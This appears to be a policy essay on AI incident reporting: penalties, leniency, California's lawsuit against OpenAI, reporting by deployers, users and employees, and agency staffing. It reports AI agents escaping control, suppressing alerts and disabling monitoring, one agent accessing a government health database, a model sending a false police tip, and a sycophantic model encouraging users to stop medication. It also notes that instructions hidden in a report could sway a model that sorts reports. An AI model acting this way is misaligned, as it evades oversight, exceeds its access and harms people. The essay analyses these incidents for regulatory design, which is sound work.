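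Two other US laws show how a legislature can protect companies without leaving victims to bear the loss. A 2004 antitrust law applies to companies that are granted leniency for confessing to a cartel. If such a company helps the victims with their lawsuits, it owes them only their actual losses, while the other cartel members can owe three times as much. The victims give up extra damages from that company in exchange for its cooperation as a witness. A 1986 law largely shields vaccine makers from lawsuits and lets people injured by vaccines claim from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. The fund has paid more than $5 billion. The antitrust approach looks easier to copy for AI, because the vaccine shield doesn't depend on reporting and an AI fund would need a reliable way to decide which injuries AI had caused.

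Leniency for developers that report their own failures could weaken deterrence. Even when a company reports its own violation, the EPA fines it for any profit it made by breaking the rules, and the FAA denies immunity to pilots with a recent violation. An AI law could use both limits, so that a developer with the same failure three years in a row can't keep avoiding penalties by reporting it.

### California's case against OpenAI

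OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a useful test of these tools because California investigated and then sued the company over the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. On 30 September, the state served OpenAI with a subpoena to compel more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose, as Duball explains in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a formal investigation into the incident that the state had announced in September.

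The lawsuit followed on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its first page, unfair competition and public nuisance. Both come from general laws that are much older than SB 53.

The state relies heavily on a contrast between what OpenAI said and what it did. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. According to the complaint, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also cites OpenAI's statements to the state during the investigation, including an admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity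 failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The Attorney General cites an October report in which the company said that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

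The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI was sued because it was open. Hugging Face went public first, so the state could have started an investigation without any disclosure from OpenAI. In its complaint, the state also criticises OpenAI for saying too little, alleging that it answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Still, lawyers at other developers will notice that the state quoted OpenAI's safety research against it, and may advise their own researchers to publish less.

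If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of its known losses of control. That gives a rough idea of how much voluntary disclosure can reveal at a company under intense public scrutiny. But the figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and OpenAI may define a loss of control differently in its public reports.

#### What the tools would have changed

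Most of the protections would have done little for OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident. The Office of Emergency Services had said that the incident didn't have to be reported under SB 53, so there was no mandatory report to protect. Immunity from action by that office wouldn't have bound the Attorney General. Under conditions like the EPA's, OpenAI probably wouldn't have qualified for a penalty discount, because the victim had found the intrusion first.

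A bar on using reports in court wouldn't have helped much either. Even if OpenAI had filed a protected report on each of its 80 or more incidents, the state could still have subpoenaed the underlying logs. It could also have relied on OpenAI's public safety promises, which no incident reporting law would protect.

The protections could have mattered more for the incidents that OpenAI hadn't made public, which numbered more than 50 by the state's count. Suppose California had offered immunity, binding on the Attorney General, to any developer that reported an escape within a few days and before outsiders found it. OpenAI would have had a reason to report the escapes that hurt nobody, and the state might have learned of a pattern before July. The state would have given up the right to penalise OpenAI for escapes it didn't know about, which is a small concession. It could still have sued over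 the attack on Hugging Face.

The possible penalties also show that SB 53 controls little of a developer's risk. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000. But it could instead count each misleading statement, and there could be a very large number of them. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related false advertising law, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. A safe harbour that covered only SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million could leave a developer exposed to a far larger liability.

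Private groups can sue over the same events. Four days before the state filed its case, four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) supports its claims with news stories, including reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health database and that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A bar on using incident reports in court wouldn't affect a case based on news stories. Protecting reports is therefore less likely to stop outsiders from suing, but developers would still face lawsuits after reporting.

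### Penalty only, protection only, or both

Suppose the company's $20 million loss in the worked case consists of $6 million in compensation for victims, $5 million in fines and punitive damages, and $9 million in lost business. Suppose also that a law waives the fines and punitive damages for companies that report promptly, and that confidentiality prevents $6 million of the lost business. Victims still receive everything they are owed. A company that reports promptly then loses $9 million instead of $20 million, so s is 0.45.

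The table compares three packages, each with audits that raise the detection probability to 0.3. As before, a candid report costs $100,000 to prepare and an empty one costs $10,000. The agency treats an empty report as silence in the first three rows but not in the last.

| Package | Candid report ($m) | Silence ($m) | Empty report ($m) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only: $15m fine for silence | 20.1 | 10.5 | 10.51 | Stays silent |
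| Protection only: no fine for silence | 9.1 | 6.0 | 6.01 | Stays silent |
| Both | 9.1 | 10.5 | 10.51 | Reports candidly |
| Both, but the agency accepts empty reports | 9.1 | 10.5 | 6.01 | Files an empty report |

Without protection, a penalty would have to exceed $47 million to work. Protection alone can't work here unless victims receive less compensation, because silence costs the company $6 million on average, and a company that reports would pay that much in compensation even if the law removed every other loss. With both tools, a fine above about $10.3 million is enough. Protection does not replace audits, because if they disappeared and the detection probability fell back to 0.1, the combined package would need a fine above $71 million.

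Real systems fit this comparison fairly well, although none is a clean experiment. NHTSA's crash order relies mainly on penalties, and Cruise's report under it was on time but left out the most important fact. The railway system relied on protection and attracted few companies. Denmark combined immunity with a legal duty to report and saw the largest increase in reports. The aviation system is voluntary and receives many reports, but pilots still risk a penalty for staying silent. If the FAA discovers the violation some other way, a pilot without a receipt from NASA can have their certificate suspended.

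The last row of the table is the hardest because an agency often can't tell whether a company is leaving facts out or doesn't know more yet. A law can make this easier by protecting only the facts that a report contains. Such a law would have protected Cruise for the collision it described but not for the dragging it left out, so the company's lawyers would have had a reason to add details to the report instead of removing them.

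For California, the combined package would mean a larger fine for failing to report, a ban on using a company's promptly filed reports against it, and immunity for near misses, which would also bind the Attorney General. The immunity could start with escapes that hurt nobody and that no outsider has discovered. These are the incidents the state is least likely to hear about otherwise, and because nobody was hurt, promising not to punish them would not cost anyone a claim to compensation.

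## Getting reports from deployers, users and employees

Even a well-protected developer can only report the incidents it knows about. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so readily that it encouraged some of them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not spotted the problem before release. Users posted examples online, and about a week later the company withdrew the update. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* to argue that a developer can't foresee all the ways people will use a model, so it needs to hear from users.

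An agency that hears only from developers misses what they miss and learns only what they are willing to tell it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examines schemes in health care, transport and cybersecurity and concludes that mandatory, voluntary and public reporting each leave gaps when used alone.

Reports from other sources also make it riskier for a developer to stay silent. In the worked case, an incident had a 10% chance of coming out even if the developer didn't report it. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a deployer reports it, and a 10% chance each that a user or an employee does. If these chances are independent, the detection probability rises to about 42%. The fine needed to make reporting worthwhile then falls from $181 million to about $28 million, or to $1.8 million with the protections in the combined package. That last figure is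 below the $3 million maximum that New York and Illinois already allow for repeat violations. The real gain would be smaller because the sources aren't independent. For example, if a hospital settles quietly with a patient, both may stay silent.

### Deployers

Deployers can see errors that look normal to the developer. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied doctors' comments on a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 consultations in a large US hospital system. The largest group of the 390 safety-related comments, 72 in all, concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions. A doctor who was in the room can recognise a wrong dose that a developer couldn't easily detect from the draft alone.

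However, 415 of the 470 doctors who used the tool left no comments, while one left 151. A single sleep specialist seems to have commented so often that sleep medicine looked like a major weakness of the tool. Doctors may correct an error without reporting it, so a lack of comments didn't mean that the notes were accurate. If an agency receives 40 reports from one hospital and none from 30 others with the same chatbot, it should suspect that the 30 aren't looking for problems.

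Staff may also not realize that AI contributed to a problem. MedStar, an American hospital group, lets staff report AI-related safety issues through its incident system, but its safety researcher Raj Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) also quotes Ratwani on simulations in which 75% of doctors missed an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient. If software automatically marked every AI-drafted order, staff could at least see when an error might have come from AI.

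Contracts also discourage hospitals from reporting. According to Ratwani, suppliers' contracts for electronic health records typically leave the hospital liable, and something similar is happening with AI. A hospital that expects to pay for the harm has little reason to document it for others. It may also be reluctant to damage its relationship with a supplier whose software would take years to replace.

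A law can require deployers to report, or a developer can put the requirement in its contracts.

| | Legal duty | Contractual duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The agency, and the developer if the law says so | The developer |
| Who enforces it | The agency | The developer, if it wants to |
| Whom it covers | Every deployer the law names, including those that run open-weight models | The developer's own customers |
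| How quickly it can change | When lawmakers or regulators act | At the next renewal |
| Main weakness | Small deployers may file empty reports | The agency may never hear about the incident |

A contract can introduce a reporting duty faster than a law can, and it can offer something in return, such as a guaranteed repair time. But a developer that would rather not know about incidents won't enforce the duty, so a contract can't replace a law.

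US rules on medical devices combine reporting to the regulator and reporting to the manufacturer fairly well. A hospital must report a death linked to a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, which must then tell the FDA. The hospital doesn't have to judge whether a fault is widespread, and its copy of the report would expose a manufacturer that kept quiet. An AI law could apply the same rules to hospitals, banks and other large deployers, and let small ones report voluntarily.

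It should also cancel contract terms that stop customers from reporting. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, did this for electronic health records. Developers that want federal certification for their software can't prohibit customers from discussing its safety.

### Users and the public

Medicine has the best measurements of how many events voluntary schemes miss. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers looked intensively for drug reactions in a hospital or general practice, then counted how many had been reported to the official scheme. Half of the studies found that at least 94% of reactions had gone unreported. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* estimated the share of reactions reported to VAERS, the US scheme for vaccines, by dividing the rate of reports of a reaction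 by its rate in separate studies of vaccinated people.

| Reaction | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Drug reactions, 37 studies | 6% (median) |
| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs, 19 studies | 15% (median) |
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after influenza vaccine | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis after the 2009 pandemic influenza vaccine | 76% |

Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The national scheme received reports of only 4% of the 674 cases over six years.

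Many of the people who fail to report adverse drug reactions are doctors and nurses, who are trained to recognise them. Chatbot users would probably do worse. In a Finnish survey, 43 of the 55 health professionals who had never reported a reaction implied that they had never noticed one, according to *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that patients' most common reason for not reporting was ignorance, which included not recognising a reaction or not knowing how to report it. Some patients assumed that the authorities already knew about serious reactions, others found reporting too much work, and some complained that nothing had come of earlier reports. People with more education were more likely to report, so an AI agency shouldn't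 assume that its reports represent all users.

Matias and Zhang recommend that New York build infrastructure that makes reporting easier. For a chatbot user, the easiest way to report is a button in the conversation that attaches the relevant messages, with the user's permission, and prompts the user to describe what happened and say whether anyone was hurt. The report should go to the agency as well as the company, because otherwise the button would be just another customer complaints channel.

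Users also need something in return for reporting. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends complaints about banks to the bank concerned, which has to respond. An AI agency could do the same with serious complaints, and tell everyone who reported a fault when the developer fixes it. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a small version of this. Over about three months, clinicians left 107 comments on an AI tool while they worked, and the project team linked each comment to an internal investigation. One comment led to a change that helped the tool distinguish past medication orders from current ones.

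None of this helps people who don't know that AI was involved. A rejected loan applicant can't use a reporting button in software that only the bank sees. The bank would have to tell applicants that AI contributed to the decision and where they can report a problem. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, but only if they have grounds to think somebody has broken the Act, and many harmed people won't know enough to have such grounds.

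### Finding patterns in individual reports

A single complaint rarely proves that a system is faulty. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people report their experiences with one AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer can fix a fault directly but may ignore or hide what it finds. An outside body can apply pressure, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money. An agency with a budget and the power to demand usage data would avoid most of these problems.

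The people who report are not a random sample of users, which makes their reports hard to combine. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a method for finding groups that a system harms unusually often. In a simplified form, a hospital could apply it to its chatbot as follows:

1. The hospital lists the groups it wants to check and works out each one's share of use. Here, children account for 10% of the medication orders that the chatbot drafts.
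2. It decides how over-represented a group must be among the reports to cause concern. If it chooses a factor of 1.5, the test looks for evidence that children make up more than 15% of reports.
3. It gives each group a score that starts at 1. Every report about a child multiplies the children's score by 1.85, and every other report multiplies it by 0.85. If children make up exactly 15% of reports, the average multiplier is 1, so the score has no tendency to become large.
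4. It raises an alarm when a score passes the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With ten groups and a 10% chance, the limit is 100. If children really make up 30% of reports, their score will typically reach 100 after about 65 reports.
5. It allows for differences in how readily people report. If staff who treat children report errors at most 1.25 times as readily as average, then over-representation by a factor of 1.5 means that errors affect children at least 1.2 times as often as average (1.5 ÷ 1.25).

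Unlike with an ordinary statistical test, the hospital can check the scores after every report and still keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. The full method also adjusts the multipliers as reports arrive, to reach a conclusion sooner.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tested the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on its settings, the method would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and April 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. The test was easier than a real search because the researchers already knew which condition to examine.

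The method also can't detect a fault that harms every group equally, since no group would be over-represented. Step 1 depends on usage data that developers often don't share, so an agency would need the power to ask for it.

### Noise, publicity and false reports

An open channel will collect many poor reports. VAERS accepts reports from anyone, whether or not the vaccine could plausibly have caused the event, and trained staff code each one, according to *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States*. *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* found 42 possible cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among the reports on that vaccine, but 28 of those reports had too little information or didn't fit the definition of the disorder.

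VAERS deals with this after the reports arrive. For COVID-19 vaccines, the CDC, the US public health agency, planned to produce automated tables from all the reports and reserve clinical review for a list of serious events such as deaths and strokes. Researchers also use simple statistical rules to decide what deserves attention. *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026) required at least three reports of the disorder, a share of that vaccine's reports at least twice as large as for other vaccines, and a test for chance. An AI agency could apply a similar rule to each model and type of failure.

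Publicity can increase the number of reports even when the underlying risk hasn't changed. VAERS received reports of 13% of anaphylaxis cases after the ordinary influenza vaccine and 76% after the 2009 pandemic vaccine, possibly because people paid more attention to the new vaccine. If the risk were the same, that difference alone would produce almost six times as many reports. An agency should therefore sort reports by the date of the conversation as well as the date of filing. If a news story triples the number of reports but most of them describe conversations from months earlier, the increase doesn't show that the model has recently become worse.

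Some faults also get more public attention than others. The flattering version of GPT-4o affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to involve ChatGPT. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that OpenAI quickly withdrew the update but took no decisive public action on these crises. They acknowledge that the second problem was probably harder to fix, but suspect that the individual stories on Reddit also put less pressure on the company. An agency should read a random sample of reports even when one topic dominates.

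Some reports will be deliberately false. Competitors may want to damage a product, and campaigners may organise mass complaints, as happens with online reviews. If each conversation has a code, the agency can check that a reported conversation took place. It can also count how many different people report a fault, so that someone who files repeatedly is counted only once.

The agency should use these checks to decide which reports to read first, without blocking the rest. A user who has deleted the conversation or is afraid to give a name may still be telling the truth. Threatening to punish inaccurate reports would deter honest users far more than organised campaigns, so any penalty should apply only to people who knowingly submit false reports.

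### Employees

Apart from the company itself, employees are the most likely source of reports about incidents that never leave the company. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against "covered employees" who report certain dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

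The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments restricted who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who notices strange log entries while fixing something else may not qualify, nor may a contractor who reviews conversations.

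A rough calculation shows how a lack of protection reduces reporting. Suppose 20 people know about an incident, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it if unprotected and a 3% chance if protected.

| Who has protection | Chance that at least one person reports |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18% |
| Only the four people on the safety team | 25% |
| All 20 | 46% |

California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any role, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers that break no law, but only if the danger is specific and substantial and comes from a catastrophic risk. The state decided that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face didn't have to be reported, so an employee who disclosed a similar escape couldn't be confident that either law applied. A simple improvement would be to protect anyone working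 for a developer, including contractors, who honestly reports an escape, a theft or a hidden incident. The EU AI Act comes closer, because it extends the EU's general whistleblower rules, which cover contractors and former employees, to people who report violations of the Act.

Rewards are another option. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum fine would be only $300,000, which is poor compensation for an engineer who may never work at a leading AI company again.

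### Outside researchers

Researchers who find security holes in ordinary software usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for AI flaws, including harmful behaviour as well as security holes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules. Developers would run disclosure programmes and promise not to sue or ban those who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it affects, including other developers whose models have the same flaw.

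But a voluntary promise of legal protection lets the company decide which research counts as legitimate. A law could set those rules instead, and require the coordination centre to send copies of serious reports to the agency. Otherwise, a developer could fix a flaw without telling the agency about the people the flaw had already harmed.

Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that disclosure programmes usually deal with one flaw at a time, whereas aggregated reporting is used to find patterns. The two complement each other. If users report many dosing errors involving children, for example, a researcher can try to reproduce the errors and find out what triggers them.

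### Public incident databases

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but few people do. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named contributors had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents by May 2024. The most frequent sources were American and European news outlets. Editors review each submission, so the quality is better than in a completely open channel, but they can't add facts that no journalist found. The paper also reports that entries often have too little detail to judge an incident's cause or severity.

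The database can show that a type of harm has occurred, provide earlier examples and, through capture-recapture, help estimate how many incidents companies haven't reported. It can't show how often a model fails, because it counts incidents that made the news and nobody knows how much the systems involved were used. It also contains few near misses. The hospital's tenfold overdose would probably appear only if the patient was harmed and somebody told a reporter.

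The database's founder, McGregor, had hoped that companies and governments would fill these gaps, but concludes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that they largely haven't, partly because companies fear lawsuits. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could make products safer, but the agency wouldn't learn about the incidents.

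McGregor also suggests that governments start with security incidents, where they have experience and face less political resistance. That is sensible if they later expand to other incidents, because a system limited to security would miss most of the harm that AI products do to users and other people.

An agency can already use the database to check on developers with little effort. For each serious new entry, it can ask the company when it learned of the incident and why it didn't file a report. The agency would learn from the answers whether the company had missed the incident, judged it to be below the reporting threshold or deliberately withheld it.

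## Keeping the system useful, affordable and up to date

A nurse who reports the chatbot's tenfold dosing error, hears nothing and sees the same error a month later probably won't report it again, because reporting took half an hour and changed nothing. In the earlier inequality, the benefit b has fallen to zero while the burden of filing, c, has not changed. Voluntary reporters then stop, as some railway companies did when they left a scheme they considered ineffective. Companies with a legal duty to report keep filing, but their reports get shorter because they have less reason to explain anything.

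### What an agency can give back

The cheapest response is an acknowledgement with a case number, which software can send within minutes. When the case closes, the agency should send a second message to confirm that the developer has corrected the error or explain why the agency took no action.

Alerts help people who didn't report. After one hospital's report, the agency could warn every other hospital with the same chatbot to check its doses. Gailmard and colleagues describe a 2022 pilot in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned more than 7,600 organisations about security weaknesses, which led to more than three million fixes.

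Pooled findings, such as a quarterly summary of common failures, become useful once the agency has enough reports. Technical help is expensive, but it may be worth the most to a small deployer. An engineer from the agency could help a hospital find out whether the model or the hospital's own settings caused an error. Access to information can also attract companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents but doesn't regulate anyone, lets outside parties join its investigations. Wei and Heim note that this makes companies more willing to take part.

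The evidence that feedback increases reporting is thin, partly because hospitals tend to introduce it along with other changes. Jonathan Benn and colleagues reviewed 23 hospital reporting schemes with feedback in *Feedback from Incident Reporting* (2009), but case studies like these can't show how many extra reports the feedback produced. A controlled study in South Australia, *Evaluation of an Intervention Aimed at Improving Voluntary Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (2007), came closer to measuring the effect. Ten hospital units got staff training, more ways to report, changes in how managers handled reports and better feedback, and ten others did not. Reporting on the wards that made the changes rose by about 60 reports per 10,000 patient days, but nobody can tell how much of that increase came from the feedback.

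Improvements in reporting can also fade. In a randomised trial in northern Portugal, published in 2006, Adolfo Figueiras and colleagues found that training sessions increased doctors' reports of drug reactions about tenfold. The effect was largest in the first four months.

An AI agency could cheaply test whether feedback encourages people to keep reporting. It could send half of its reporters a simple receipt and the other half a full account of the outcome, then compare how many in each group report again within a year. If 20% of the first group and 30% of the second did so, about 300 reporters in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

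### How many analysts the agency needs

Suppose an agency receives 400 reports a month, and an analyst needs six hours to read each one, question the reporter, look for similar cases and reply. That is 2,400 hours of work a month, enough for 16 analysts who each have 150 hours a month for it. At $200,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $3.2 million a year. By comparison, the US AI Safety Institute, then the main federal body for AI safety, had a budget of $10 million for 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

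Suppose a news story or a wider reporting duty doubles the number of reports to 800 a month, and the agency hires nobody. The table assumes analysts handle reports in the order they arrive.

| Time since the increase | Reports waiting | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 400 | 1 month |
| 3 months | 1,200 | 3 months |
| 6 months | 2,400 | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4,800 | 12 months |

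After half a year, a report about a fault that is still hurting people would wait another six months before anyone opened it. The analysts could instead spend three hours on each report, but they would probably first drop the questions and the reply, which are the parts reporters notice.

Sixteen analysts are also too few in practice for 400 reports a month, because one month with 460 reports creates a backlog that lasts until a quieter month. Twenty analysts would have a fifth of their time free for surges.

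#### What automated sorting can and cannot relieve

Software can catch missing dates, group duplicates, match a report with earlier ones and send it to the right specialist. If this cut the work from 6 hours per report to 4.5, the 800 reports would still need 3,600 hours, or 24 analysts. Much of the remaining time goes on work that officials have to do themselves, such as getting a company to hand over its logs and deciding whether to believe its explanation.

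The agency saves more if software also picks out reports that don't need a full review. If analysts can close 40% of the reports after half an hour each, the workload falls to 2,320 hours, and 16 analysts are enough again. But if 2% of the closed reports describe serious incidents, the agency misses about six of these every month. It should spend the remaining 80 hours on full reviews of randomly chosen closed reports. Each would take four more hours, so the agency could review 20 a month and would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one missed serious incident within six months.

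Using a language model to sort reports brings two further risks. Someone could hide instructions to the model in a report to make it look trivial. And if the agency uses a model made by a company it oversees, that company's product helps determine which complaints about the company get a full review.

CISA was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild core teams, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). In November 2026 it also added more detailed questions to its voluntary reporting form, using a standard vocabulary for hackers' methods, so it can connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. Universities can also add capacity. Gailmard and colleagues cite RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators that found adverse drug reactions faster than the FDA did alone.

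### One incident, several reports

The companies that file reports also have limited staff, and one event can fall under several laws. Suppose an energy company in the EU uses AI software to rank job applicants. An attacker exploits a flaw in the software, copies the applicants' CVs and changes the scores so that the software rejects women. The energy company and the software's provider might have to file four reports between them.

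| Who files | Law | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maker | Cyber Resilience Act (product security) | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72 |
| Software maker | AI Act, Article 73, once the high-risk rules apply | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 2 days for a widespread infringement |
| Energy company | GDPR (privacy) | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
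| Energy company | NIS2 Directive (cybersecurity of essential services) | National cyber authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72 |

Each law has its own definitions, so lawyers may have to examine the same event four times. This especially discourages companies from reporting near misses. In the earlier example, staying silent about a near miss cost a company $20,000 on average. With full legal protection, a single $6,000 report would be worth filing, but four would cost $24,000, more than staying silent.

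Multiple reports of the same incident can be useful because different sources may know different things. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, in which air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. Duplication is wasteful when one company has to enter the same facts several times.

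The AI Act already limits some of this duplicate reporting. If another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty on the provider of a stand-alone high-risk system, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The provider in this example would still have to file a report because the software discriminated against women.

#### The delayed US rule

An AI law could copy the legal protections in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law on cyberattacks. CIRCIA will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and transport to tell CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about serious attacks within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and about ransom payments within 24 hours. As of December 2026, these duties don't bind anyone because the rule they depend on has not taken effect.

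CISA published a proposed rule for reporting cyber incidents in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. It then aimed for May 2026 (The Record, *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*), and later for September, after a lapse in funding delayed meetings with industry (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

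In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, with $1.4 billion falling on industry and $1.2 billion on the government. It expected the rule to affect about 316,000 organisations, which would file about 210,000 reports, at roughly $6,700 per report for industry and $5,700 for the government. But industry's largest estimated cost was becoming familiar with the rule, which an organisation has to do even if nobody attacks it. Making it obvious who is exempt could therefore save more than shortening the form. The final rule may change these figures.

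Companies objected that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents and that CISA had done little to fit the rule to existing requirements, according to Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026). A panel told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, that one attack on a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies (Ampyx Cyber, *CIRCIA Harmonization*). The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, replied that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

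CIRCIA itself contains a partial remedy. A company doesn't have to report to CISA if it has already sent a substantially similar report to another federal agency and the two agencies have agreed to share such reports. An AI law could include the same exemption. It could also create a single point of contact, like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which passes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other incidents to the agencies responsible. Gailmard and colleagues would build on existing systems where possible. For example, reports of faults in AI medical devices would go to the FDA, which could flag them to other agencies.

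#### Europe's single platform

The EU is further ahead. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They file once, through a single platform, with the cyber response team of the country where they are based. That team normally forwards the report to the other countries where the product is available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. It can delay this only for security reasons and in exceptional circumstances.

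In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under several laws, including the GDPR, the NIS2 Directive and the rules on digital resilience in finance. The proposal did not cover serious incidents under the AI Act. The energy company in the example could use one channel for both of its reports, but the software maker would still have to report the discrimination separately. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the plan, and ENISA would then need time to build the system, so companies still have to use the separate channels in December 2026.

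### Public access and candour

All 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public some access to their data. Outsiders use the data to check the agencies' work and find things the agencies missed. For example, researchers have searched the FDA's drug reports for early signs of dangerous interactions between medicines.

A company that expects the public to read its report will write less. California has mostly favoured candid reports over public access. The state will share incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, but not with the public (CalMatters, 2025). The annual public summary won't identify the models involved. This protects companies, but it prevents a hospital from finding out whether its chatbot has a record of dosing errors.

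An agency could name the developer when a model causes harm, but describe only the failure when it is a near miss. If a model has injured someone, the victim, a court or a journalist may well name the developer anyway, so publishing the name does relatively little to discourage candid reporting. Readers might still guess which developer was involved in a near miss, so the agency should release these descriptions in batches, perhaps a year later. It could give approved researchers the full reports sooner, under a duty of confidentiality. Any urgent safety warning should name the product immediately.

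### Why counts mislead without a denominator

Once an agency publishes adverse event counts, people will use them to rank products. But the counts mean little unless people also know how much each product is used.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents in a year | 300 | 60 |
| Conversations in a year | 3 billion | 200 million |
| Reported incidents per million conversations | 0.1 | 0.3 |
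| Share of incidents that someone reports | 50% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents, reported or not | 600 | 600 |
| Estimated incidents per million conversations | 0.2 | 3 |

Chatbot A has five times as many reports as chatbot B, but only a third as many per conversation. If A's developer also looks harder for incidents, the real gap is larger, with B's rate of harm 15 times A's. An agency that published only the first row would steer customers towards the more dangerous product and punish the more honest company.

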